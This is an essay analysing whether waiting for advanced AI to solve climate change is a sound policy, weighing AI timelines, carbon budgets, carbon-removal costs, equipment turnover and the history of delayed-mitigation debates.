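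In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in 2026, 14 years before the survey's 2040 cutoff. One result can't prove that 30% was a bad estimate, but it shows that long delays are not inevitable.

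Forecasters who move a date by 37 years in six years also show that they didn't know it, which is a reason to spread the probability over more years, both earlier and later, rather than just pushing it back. AI companies' forecasts deserve a further discount because these companies need investors. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, so people will soon be able to judge that forecast.

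### How long the climate can wait

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions, known as a carbon budget. In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit about 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or about 1,055 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C. At the 2025 rate, the 1.5°C budget would run out around the end of 2029 and the 2°C budget around the end of 2050. Estimates of the 1.5°C date vary by a couple of years because so little of that budget is left.

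The world is not on course to stay within either budget. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite an October 2026 UN report that warming will exceed 1.5°C and could reach 2.8°C by 2100.

An AI solution would have to start well before a carbon budget ran out, because emissions would take time to fall. If they fell to zero in a straight line over 20 years, the world would emit as much in that time as in ten years at today's rate. To stay within the 2°C budget, the decline would have to begin by about 2041. If AI needed four years to find the remedy, the AI would have to arrive by about 2037, or by about 2032 if the decline took 30 years.

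Even AI that arrived in 2028 would be too late to keep within the 1.5°C budget on any realistic schedule, and could only help bring temperatures back down later. For 2°C, Metaculus's forecast of 2033 would be early enough with a 20-year decline but slightly too late with a 30-year one. The survey's forecast of 2047 would be too late with either.

The recent evidence from AI companies deserves more weight than a survey from 2023. A chance of 0.6 to 0.9 that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2037 seems defensible, though the range is wide because no one knows much about the timing. Even if the chance is 0.9, AI that arrived in time would still need an 89% chance of leading to a solution to meet the threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example.

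Cutting emissions now would push this deadline back and make AI more likely to arrive in time. If countries cut emissions by a quarter immediately and held them there, the 2°C budget would last about 33 years instead of 25, and the latest arrival date in the 20-year example would move from 2037 to about 2045. If they instead relied on AI and let emissions rise by a tenth, that date would be about 2035, and AI would be less likely to arrive in time.

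### Temperature targets and irreversible losses

A temperature target is a soft deadline, because the harm from missing it is in proportion to the delay. A year of global emissions adds roughly 0.02°C of warming, so a solution that came five years late for the 2°C budget would leave the world about a tenth of a degree hotter than planned. That would do real harm, but carbon removal could later undo the extra warming.

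An irreversible loss is different, because a late solution doesn't recover any of it. The clearest examples are tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. A 2022 review in *Science*, led by David Armstrong McKay, put the most likely threshold for tropical coral reefs at 1.5°C, within a range of 1 to 2°C, and estimated that the reefs would die off within about a decade. With warming already at about 1.4°C, AI that arrived in 2030 could be too late to save most of them.

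The review gave the same central threshold for the West Antarctic ice sheet, with a range of 1 to 3°C, but estimated that collapse would take about 2,000 years, or 500 at the fastest. A system this slow may survive a few decades above its threshold if temperatures then fall. Late carbon removal might therefore still save the ice sheet, though nobody can be sure how long removal could be delayed.

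Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds lie, so governments can't derive a deadline from them, but every further tenth of a degree of warming risks crossing one. If the ice sheet's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 1.4 and 3°C, warming from 1.4 to 2°C would bring a 37.5% chance of crossing it, and each additional tenth would add about six percentage points.

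## Whether advanced AI could solve climate change once it existed

Suppose AI far more capable than any human engineer arrives in 2032. The world would still have the same power plants, steelworks and cars as the day before. To solve climate change with the AI's help, people would have to invent better technology, build it, get companies and households to adopt it, and remove some of the carbon dioxide already in the air.

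Advanced AI would speed up discovery more than any other part of cutting emissions, and much remains to be discovered. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that almost half of the emissions cuts on the way to net zero in 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. It also describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool that identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had found before. But researchers still have to make each promising crystal in a laboratory and test whether it works in a battery or a solar cell.

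Suppose a new battery needs four years of searching, three years of testing, three years for the first large factory and ten years to win most of the market. AI that made the search almost instant and halved the testing would cut the total from 20 years to about 14 and a half. Any further gain would have to come from faster construction and adoption.

### What existing AI could save by 2035

The main estimates of AI's climate benefits are for AI much like today's. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, finds that existing applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. The total comes from many modest improvements, such as better control of heating and cooling, which can save around 10% of a building's energy, better routes and driving, which can save 5 to 10% in transport, and a better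 fuel mix, which can make cement production over 2% more efficient. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as saying the savings equal around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035.

The estimate depends heavily on adoption. The IEA sees "no momentum" that could ensure adoption, and warns that the effect might be marginal even in 2035. Many companies lack the data, digital equipment or skilled staff needed for it. Greater efficiency may also lead people to use more energy, which economists call a rebound effect. For example, self-driving cars could draw passengers away from public transport.

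The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4%. The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, but growth could plausibly cancel most or all of the saving. An intelligence explosion would probably bring faster growth than the IEA modelled, so AI would have to save more energy to offset the added demand.

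Stern and colleagues give a higher estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. They rated low-carbon products on how affordable, attractive and accessible they are, then judged how AI would change those ratings. They converted each combination of ratings into a market share using an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies had spread. They also added some direct efficiency gains.

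| Sector | Main changes they expect from AI | Billion tonnes saved in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind capacity delivers up to 20% more power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18 to 50% of the market, instead of 8 to 14% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars | People share more trips and buy more electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |

More than half of the highest total depends on alternatives replacing as much as half of all meat and dairy by 2035. AI may well find proteins with better taste and texture, but the modellers relied on their own judgement in predicting that so many people would switch so soon. The electricity figure would also be hard to reach. Better forecasts don't increase the amount of sunlight, so much of the extra power would have to come from output that grids now turn away. A grid could gain 20% in that way alone only if it were wasting a sixth of its potential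 output.

The total could also be too low, because the three sectors cause only about half of global emissions. But Stern and colleagues find that AI would move those sectors only 36% of the way from their expected path to an ambitious one. Their estimate excludes rebound effects and any use of AI that increases emissions, such as finding more oil. Their data are not public, so the estimate is hard to check.

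None of this sets a limit on what a superintelligence could do. The IEA excludes breakthroughs, so critics misuse its 5% figure if they cite it as the most that AI could ever save. Stern and colleagues consider current AI, though they credit it with finding better proteins and batteries. But optimists can't simply extrapolate from these savings either. Perfect heating controls can save only the energy that a building wastes, and after that somebody has to insulate the walls or replace the boiler. A superintelligence would have to provide something different, such as clean power that costs less than running a coal plant that is already paid for.

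### The evidence behind the claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. They came from eight prominent sources, including the IEA report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and documents from Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work, 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing.

Some citations were also poor. The IEA claimed that AI could avoid up to half of the waste in building materials and cited the website of a cost-estimating company, where Joshi found no primary evidence. Google reported that its rooftop-mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, but that figure was the entire saving from the solar panels, including any panels that people would have installed without the tool.

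Joshi's review is good evidence that companies have documented their claims badly, but weak evidence that the real savings are small. A claim with no citation can still be true, and Joshi counted claims without weighting them by the tonnes of emissions each was said to save. Campaign groups published the review, and its coding left out the modelling behind the IEA's and Stern's totals.

The review's other main finding is that 150 of the 154 claims were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as wind forecasting and image recognition. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, were about consumer generative AI such as chatbots. Yet Joshi cites scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. Joshi argues that companies are using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the emissions of generative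 AI.

This is a strong argument about today's data centres. Suppose a company's chatbots cause a million tonnes of emissions, while its wind forecasts, which run on a few small servers, save two million. The company could close the chatbots' data centre and still save the two million tonnes, so those savings don't justify keeping it open.

The argument works less well for superintelligence, which AI companies are trying to build from large general models like those behind their chatbots. Joshi's sources date from 2023 to 2025, before such models could do much original mathematics. The classification also makes the contrast sharper than it might otherwise be, because it counts as traditional a generative model that designs molecules from a narrow set of chemical data.

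### AI's own electricity and emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.5% of the 32,402 terawatt-hours the world generated, a total reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). In its November 2026 outlook, the agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

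Data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes a year when the IEA published its 2025 report. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the agency now expects these emissions to rise 70% by 2030, to about 300 million tonnes if the rise starts from that level. Natural gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China. The IEA's April update projected emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

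The 1.4 billion tonnes that existing AI could save in 2035 is four times the data centres' emissions, so if companies and households achieved only a quarter of those savings, they would just offset the emissions. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's emissions, since data centres also store files and stream videos. Joshi cites an estimate that AI itself caused 33 to 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. But servers cause emissions as soon as a company switches them on, while the savings depend on thousands of other organisations changing how they work.

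Efficiency gains alone are unlikely to reduce AI's energy use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but video generation and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. An intelligence explosion would mean running enormous numbers of agents.

If advanced AI raised data centres' electricity demand to 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, all from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the resulting emissions would be 1.6 billion tonnes a year. That is about 4% of the 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide projected in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The increase would be serious, but most emissions would still come from other sources. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, likewise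 thought people had overstated both the fear that AI would greatly worsen climate change and the hope that AI alone would solve it.

### Removing ten years of emissions

A government that waits for AI to solve climate change will also need it to deal with the emissions released in the meantime. The Global Carbon Project expects total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, to reach 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. Ten years at that rate would add 433 billion tonnes and roughly 0.2°C of warming.

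Suppose machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air use 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, including storage. Electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and everything else, such as equipment, labour and wells, costs $280 per tonne. These are round numbers for illustration. Energy then costs $120 per tonne and the whole job $400 per tonne. The table compares this with two better cases:

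| Case | Electricity per tonne | Total cost per tonne | Electricity for 433 billion tonnes | Cost for 433 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2,000 kWh at $60/MWh | $400 | 866,000 TWh | $173 trillion |
| Much cheaper energy | 2,000 kWh at $10/MWh | $300 | 866,000 TWh | $130 trillion |
| Cheaper energy and better machines | 500 kWh at $10/MWh | $80 | 216,500 TWh | $35 trillion |

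In the first case, the job would take almost 27 years' worth of the world's present electricity generation. Spread over 30 years, it would cost nearly $6 trillion a year, about what Friedman says it would cost to decarbonise the world economy. The power would have to be clean, because a machine running on coal power would cause nearly two tonnes of emissions for each tonne it captured.

Cutting the price of electricity by five sixths lowers the total cost by only a quarter, because most of the cost is not electricity. Most of the large saving in the last row comes from the assumption that AI improves the machines enough to reduce the other costs from $280 to $75 per tonne.

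Physics limits how far the energy use can fall. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.043% of the air, and separating it takes at least this much energy per mole:

minimum energy = RT ln(1/x)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature in kelvin and x the share of carbon dioxide in the air. At 25°C the minimum is about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and no machine could use less, even if a superintelligence designed it. Removing 433 billion tonnes at that limit would take about 1.6 years of electricity generation at the present rate. The limit is far below 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so large improvements are physically possible, and energy need not make large-scale removal impossible.

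Even the best row in the table supports continuing cheap emissions cuts. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $80 in 20 years, that is equivalent to about $44 today at a 3% discount rate. A government that can avoid emitting a tonne for $20 now should do so even if it is certain the better machines will arrive. Waiting would cost more than twice as much, and the carbon dioxide would do damage in the meantime. A cut that costs $300 a tonne is much harder to defend if the government is that certain.

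### Cooling the planet without removing the carbon

Reflecting sunlight would work much faster than carbon removal. Aircraft could spread particles high in the atmosphere and cool the planet within a year or so, as Mount Pinatubo's eruption did. AI might find safer particles or better predict how spraying would change rainfall. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and continue to acidify the oceans, and people would have to keep spraying until they had removed it.

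The method could give countries more time to remove carbon, though they might need decades. If they masked 0.5°C of warming and then removed carbon at the pace in the example, 0.2°C every 30 years, they would have to spray for about 75 years. With the 0.5% annual chance of permanent failure that Hartzmark and Shue assume, the programme would have about a 31% chance of ending too early. Faster removal would reduce that risk. Governments would also have to agree on who sets the temperature, and more intelligence might not make that easier.

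### How long existing equipment lasts

Carbon removal can lower temperatures only after the world has nearly stopped emitting, which requires replacing a huge number of machines. A car typically lasts about 15 years and a coal plant about 40. A blast furnace, the core of a traditional steelworks, needs a new lining roughly every 20 years, and that is the natural time for its owner to switch to a cleaner process.

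Suppose every replacement is clean from 2035 onwards, nobody scraps anything early, and the ages of existing machines are evenly spread:

| Equipment | Time between replacements | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 years | 2042 or 2043 | 2050 |
| Blast furnaces | 20 years | 2045 | 2055 |
| Coal plants | 40 years | 2055 | 2075 |

Staying within the 2°C carbon budget could require emissions to fall to zero over about 20 years. At the normal rate of replacement, half the coal plants would still be running then, so their owners would have to close them early. AI could make this cheaper by lowering the price of clean power. Otherwise, governments would have to compensate the owners or force them to close the plants.

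Decisions made before advanced AI arrives also matter. A steel company that relines a furnace in 2030 won't have to choose again between relining it and switching to a cleaner process until about 2050. If the government helps the company switch in 2030, there will be one less furnace to replace when the AI arrives. If the government waited until 2033 to help, the company would have to scrap a nearly new lining.

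The world is currently replacing its equipment too slowly. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) cites an IEA projection that governments' stated policies lead to about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. The agency's path to net zero would require investment in electrification to average around $800 billion a year by 2035, nearly three times its recent level.

### Robots that build more robots

Optimists can reply that these times assume people do the replacement work. If AI ran the factories, and the factories produced robots that could build more factories, construction would speed up too. AI could also make new equipment so cheap that owners would scrap old equipment early.

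The carbon-removal example shows how much growth in construction capacity could matter. Removing 433 billion tonnes over 30 years would take about 14,400 plants, each capturing a million tonnes a year. At a constant 15 plants a year, companies would need 960 years to build them all. If their capacity doubled every two years, they would need about 18 years, and if it doubled every year, about ten.

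Nobody has built a robot workforce that grows like this, but people can build quickly when there is enough money in it. The IEA has tracked 93 data-centre sites designed for AI, and Asianet Newsable reports their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. The IEA also says AI now allows broader automation in industrial design and production, and venture capital for industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025.

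Waits for grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips are slowing the same building boom, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Five technology companies face these delays even though they now invest more each year than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, and some of them have AI models that are among the best. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that robots would speed up construction only gradually at first. It doesn't prove that a superintelligence would face the same delays, because today's AI can't run a turbine factory. The capture plants would also need far more power than the data centres, about 3,300 gigawatts around the clock on the starting assumptions.

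### Permits, politics and ownership

Critics can accept all of this and still expect delay, because robots don't shorten planning disputes. If a power line takes eight years to get its permits and two years to build, robots that build it in half the time save only one year out of ten. A parliament could shorten the eight-year permit process now, without AI.

The IEA already reports communities pushing back against data centres, and thousands of carbon-removal plants could meet the same resistance. Better technology might reduce some of it. For example, fewer landowners would object to power lines if robots could bury them cheaply. But public hearings exist partly to give people time to object, and a community that wanted that time would become more suspicious if machines worked faster.

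An AI company that owned a cheap method of removing carbon could still charge a high price for it. If only that company could remove carbon for $80 a tonne, and the next best method cost $400, it could charge almost $400. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on licensing terms before anyone makes the discovery, or by funding the research themselves. Stern and colleagues also argue that governments should take an active role, because they don't expect markets alone to direct AI towards the most useful climate work.

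Another problem is that carbon removal has no natural customers. A household might buy a cheap heat pump to save money, but it gains almost nothing by paying to remove its share of the carbon dioxide. Taxpayers would have to cover most of the cost, which is more than $1 trillion a year for 30 years even in the cheapest case. A government that cut its mitigation budget to save money might struggle to persuade voters to pay for removal later.

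These obstacles make a complete rescue much less likely than a useful discovery. If AI far beyond today's arrived by 2037, it would probably make several clean technologies much cheaper. The chance that it would also lead people to end nearly all emissions in time to stay below 2°C, without the mitigation that governments would otherwise have paid for, is perhaps 0.1 to 0.4. This range is a judgement, since nobody has data on superintelligence. Fast growth in robot manufacturing would be the best reason to raise it. Multiplying it by the earlier range of 0.6 to 0.9 for timely arrival gives a chance of complete rescue of roughly 0.06 to 0.36, which would justify postponing only the most expensive emissions cuts.

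## What happened when climate policy counted on future technology

Climate policy has already raised the question of whether to rely on future technology. In the 1990s, economists argued about whether to postpone emissions cuts until better technology made them cheaper. Later, the scenarios that informed climate policy came to rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with methods that hardly anyone had tried. These episodes provide evidence on the effects of delay and on whether hoping for future technology weakens present efforts.

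### The argument for cutting later

The 1992 climate treaty aimed to stabilise the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Carbon dioxide had risen from about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation to 354 in 1990, and it is now about 430. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate experts, had drawn up emissions paths leading to levels between 350 and 750 ppm, but it had not asked whether the world could realistically move away from fossil fuels that way. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew new paths that took the economy into account, with higher emissions than the IPCC's paths in the early decades and lower emissions later.

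Supporters of this approach gave four reasons. Clean technology would get cheaper, existing power plants could run until they wore out, and nature would have more time to absorb early emissions. Governments could also earn a return on money they didn't spend on cuts. If avoiding a tonne of carbon cost $100, a government could invest $31 at 5% and have enough to pay for the same cut in 2020.

That example comes from a paper by Richels, Edmonds, Wigley and Howard Gruenspecht, published alongside Manne's *Hedging Strategies for Global Carbon Dioxide Abatement*. Using four economic models, they found that choosing both when and where to cut emissions could lower the cost of a 20% reduction for rich countries by more than 80%. Most of the saving came from choosing where, since paying for cheap cuts in other countries saved well over half by itself.

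None of them recommended doing nothing. Richels and his co-authors wanted a sustained research programme and warned that the cuts could not wait indefinitely, because the carbon budget was finite. Manne wrote that "delay should not be confused with inaction," and reported that most of the seven models he compared supported a carbon tax of $5 to $10 a ton in 2000, rising over time.

The seven models assumed that governments would learn shortly after 2020 how bad warming would be, and could then cut emissions rapidly if necessary. In the worst case, the climate was very sensitive and the damage very high. The modellers gave each of these a 5% chance and treated them as independent, so the worst case had a probability of only 0.25%. A risk that small gives a government little reason to cut emissions quickly before it knows how bad warming will be.

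The world has since delayed at least as much as Wigley and colleagues proposed. Their path to a limit of 550 ppm let emissions rise from almost 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about 40 billion over roughly 40 years, and then fall. The world now emits more than 40 billion tonnes a year. The comparison is rough because methods of counting emissions from deforestation have changed, but the world seems to have passed that peak about a decade early. The 550 ppm limit was also loose, since policymakers later associated 2°C of warming with about 450 ppm.

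This doesn't refute the economic argument. Wigley and colleagues were looking for a cheaper way to meet a fixed limit, and they didn't predict that governments would adopt it. But delaying cuts is cheaper only if later governments make the steep cuts that remain, and the governments that delay can't force their successors to make them.

### Inertia

The best-known reply came from the British energy economist Michael Grubb. In *Technologies, energy systems and the timing of CO2 emissions abatement* (Grubb, 1997), he took up the arguments for delay one by one. In the version he gave at the same workshop as Manne, he concluded that each had a counterargument based just as much on economics. For example, scrapping a power plant early is expensive, but some plants wear out every year and growing economies need new ones, so a government can cut emissions by making the new ones clean. On the delayed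 path to 550 ppm, the world would instead build at least as much new fossil-fuel equipment over the next few decades as it already had, and then replace that new equipment with clean alternatives.

Grubb called the delayed approach "do R&D, then sprint". He preferred a "steady walk", in which governments keep making cheap emissions cuts while technology improves, and can slow down if the next cuts prove too expensive.

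Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put a number on the cost of sprinting. In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²

x is the share of emissions that the world avoids, A is how much that share rises in the year, and D is roughly the number of years the energy system takes to change. The first term is the cost of keeping emissions low, and the second is the cost of changing quickly.

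Suppose a country wants to go from no cuts to 20%, and D is 50. If it takes 20 years, x rises by 0.01 a year, and the second term is 0.25 a year, or 5 in total. If it takes ten years, the second term is 1 a year, or 10 in total, so halving the time doubles the cost of changing.

Most earlier models behaved as if D were about 20 years, which is a fair average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 was more realistic. Buildings and roads last longer than power stations, and new energy sources had typically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their eventual potential. They then calculated how much more the world would pay if it started cutting in 2020 instead of 1997. With a discount rate of 3%, the extra cost was:

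| Limit on carbon dioxide | If D is 20 years | If D is 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25% | 70% |
| 550 ppm | 3% | 10% |

The concentration limit matters even more than the inertia. Someone aiming to stay below 550 ppm could reasonably think a 20-year delay would not be disastrous, but someone aiming for 450 ppm could not.

The two sides also disagreed about how likely a strict limit was. When Ha-Duong and colleagues made limits of 450, 550 and 650 ppm equally likely, the best policy was to cut emissions by 9 to 14% by 2020. When the limit was certain to be 550 ppm, the best cut was only 3 to 7%. The best cuts were larger under uncertainty because rushing to meet a strict limit costs more than making early cuts that prove unnecessary. Manne's group reasoned similarly but gave its bad case a 0.25% chance instead of one in three, and favoured waiting.

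### Where cheaper technology comes from

Grubb also disputed the inertia model's assumption that technology improves by 1% a year whatever governments do, arguing that companies improve what they expect to sell. The cost of wind power fell by two thirds in the 1980s while California was subsidising a market for it. In the 1930s, engineers in Central Europe developed refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, but work on them largely stopped once chlorofluorocarbons took over the market. It resumed only when governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer.

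Economists call part of this process learning by doing, meaning that a technology gets cheaper as people gain experience making and using it. If clean technology improves this way, a government that waits for it to become cheap delays the improvement.

An invented example shows why the source of the improvement matters. Suppose a country has to avoid 100 units of emissions over two decades. In the first decade, the cost is half the square of the amount it avoids. The same formula applies in the second decade, but multiplied by k, which is below 1 if technology improves.

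| How technology improves | k in the second decade | Best amount to avoid in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 1 | 50 |
| By itself | 0.5 | 33 |
| Through use | 1 minus 1% for each unit avoided in the first decade | 45 |

If technology improves by itself, the country should do a third of the work now and leave the rest until later. If technology improves only through use, the country should do slightly less than half of the work now. A country that wrongly assumes technology improves by itself avoids 33 units when it should avoid 45, and pays about 10% too much in total. The opposite mistake makes it pay about 6% too much.

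*Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) finds the same pattern in a much fuller model. With a fixed limit on warming, learning by doing weakens the case for waiting but doesn't reverse it. Grubb had made the stronger claim that technology which responds to emissions limits turns the argument for waiting "on its head". If the government instead weighs the cost of cuts against the damage from warming, learning can raise or lower the best level of early cuts.

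If a government can make technology cheaper by funding research, it has good reason to spend that money early but not to cut emissions early, because the cuts will cost less once the research has succeeded. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, compared research with learning by doing and found that neither changed the best timing of emissions cuts much in their simulations. Ha-Duong and colleagues had suggested that a model with both inertia and learning by doing would justify even bigger early cuts, but when Schwoon and Tol built one, they found that learning had only a small, and perhaps negative, effect on early cuts.

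Learning by doing is therefore a weaker reason to cut emissions fast than its supporters often suggest. It is a better reason to subsidise young technologies. A government that accepted this in 2000, for example, would have bought solar panels before closing its coal plants. In Coppens and colleagues' simulations, firms should initially make cuts that cost $73 a tonne more if technology improves through use than if it improves by itself. Almost all of that difference comes from a subsidy for using new technology.

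The researchers were closer on policy than their disagreement suggests. In *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures* (Grübler and Messner, 1998), a detailed energy model with fixed technology and a 7% discount rate reproduced the delayed path almost exactly over the first few decades. Yet Grübler and Messner concluded that action had to start immediately, more through research and demonstration plants than through deep emissions cuts. Goulder's review, *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, likewise found that studies differed on timing but all supported starting some emissions cuts at once.

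People can also lose what they have learned. Grübler and Messner describe the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner whose production fell from 41 aircraft in 1974 to six in 1977 and then recovered. Lockheed had laid off many of the people who knew how to build it, and the aircraft of the early 1980s cost more, adjusted for inflation, than those of the early 1970s. A government that stops building power lines while it waits for AI could also lose skilled workers and pay more when it starts again.

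None of the models can be used to determine what makes technology improve. The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* acknowledged that economists had no adequate theory of how technology responds to policy. Coppens and colleagues surveyed 22 families of climate-economy models and found that most are still built on the assumption that technology improves by itself. When waiting comes out as the best policy in such a model, that is partly because of this assumption.

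### Solar power as a test case

Solar power has fallen in price further than any other major energy source. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the cost of a solar module, adjusted for inflation, at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. Large solar plants cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported by SolarQuarter (2026). The agency's own report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), gives an average of $44 per megawatt-hour for power from new plants and says the decline is now slowing.

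A billion dollars bought about nine times as much solar power in 2025 as in 2010. Someone who favours waiting can argue that a government that built its solar plants in 2010 therefore paid far too much. Supporters of early action can reply that the price fell because people bought panels when they were expensive. Coppens and colleagues make this argument, writing that solar cells would still be expensive if nobody had installed them on a large scale.

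The usual evidence doesn't settle whether producing more solar panels made them cheaper. The cost of a module has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced has doubled, so the fall from $4.08 to $1.08 corresponds to about six doublings. But laboratories were also improving solar cells throughout those years. If that research lowered the cost, panels would have become cheaper anyway, and the lower prices would have caused the boom in sales. A graph of cost against production would look much the same in either case.

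Kavlak and colleagues tried to get around this by working out what had changed in the modules and factories. They wrote a module's cost as an equation with variables such as its efficiency, the price of silicon, the amount of silicon it used and the size of the factory. This let them calculate how much each change had contributed to the decline in cost and judge whether it came from research, larger factories or practice on the production line. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% between 1980 and 2012, which accounted for almost a quarter of the decline. A typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt to 1,000.

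Over the whole period, research by governments and companies was the most important cause. After 2001, the savings from larger factories became nearly as important. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of practice on the production line, mattered less. But companies had paid for much of the research and built the large factories because government policies had created customers for their products. MIT News, reporting the study, says these policies "played a critical role". In the 1990s, Grubb had similarly argued that companies direct their research towards the markets they expect.

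The study supports both sides to some extent. Research contributed the most, as people who wanted to wait for better technology would have expected. But much of that research would not have happened if everyone had waited.

A small country that bought nothing until 2025 did very well financially, because Germany, China and others had already paid for the improvement. The world as a whole couldn't have done this. The government with the climate budget might likewise save money by letting others pay for the next technology, such as carbon removal, but if every government did the same, nobody would pay for it.

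Solar power is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. Buying a technology early doesn't always make it cheap, and governments have supported other technologies that achieved far less.

### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

In the 1990s, the advocates of delay hoped for cheaper ways to avoid emissions. Around 2007, climate scenarios began to include ways to remove carbon dioxide already emitted. The main method was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which a power station burns plants that absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, then captures the gas and stores it underground.

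The models that produce these scenarios search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target, and discounting makes late removal look very cheap. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $200 in 2070. At a discount rate of 5%, that counts as about $17 in 2020, so the model selects it over avoiding a tonne in 2020 for $50. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, point out that this is why future removal replaces early cuts in the scenarios. Modellers also included later removal because emissions kept rising, and without it many models found almost no path that met the target.

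Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) soon became standard in climate scenarios. In *Biophysical and economic limits to negative CO2 emissions*, Smith and colleagues (2016) counted 116 scenarios in the IPCC's collection that gave a likely chance of staying below 2°C, of which 101 relied on removing carbon dioxide in the second half of the century. On average, BECCS removed about 12 billion tonnes a year by 2100, more than a quarter of what the world emits now.

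Some climate scientists objected. Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, warned that BECCS was unproven and that its widespread use in scenarios might become a "dangerous distraction". Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, called reliance on such technology "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They rejected the comparison with insurance because a plan that emits more now and counts on removal later offers no protection if the removal fails.

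Very little of the technology exists so far. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. New methods, including BECCS and machines that capture carbon from the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes. The scenarios' 12 billion tonnes is about 9,000 times that amount.

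The scenarios place most of the removal after 2050, so that gap is less serious than it looks. To grow from 1.3 million to 12 billion tonnes by 2100, the new methods would have to double about every six years, and solar power grew much faster than that. But people wanted to buy solar power, while carbon removal has no natural customers and remains expensive. BECCS would also need enormous areas of land to grow its plants. The scenarios haven't failed yet, but the growth they require has barely started, and the world has already emitted the carbon dioxide that the removal was supposed to offset.

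### A series of technological promises

In their 2020 article, McLaren and Markusson argue that BECCS was one of a series. They divide the history of climate targets into five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own favoured technologies:

| Phase | How governments stated the goal | Main technological promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests | The UK's nuclear revival produced one new plant |
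| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power plants | Fuel switching went furthest, and carbon capture hardly left the laboratory |
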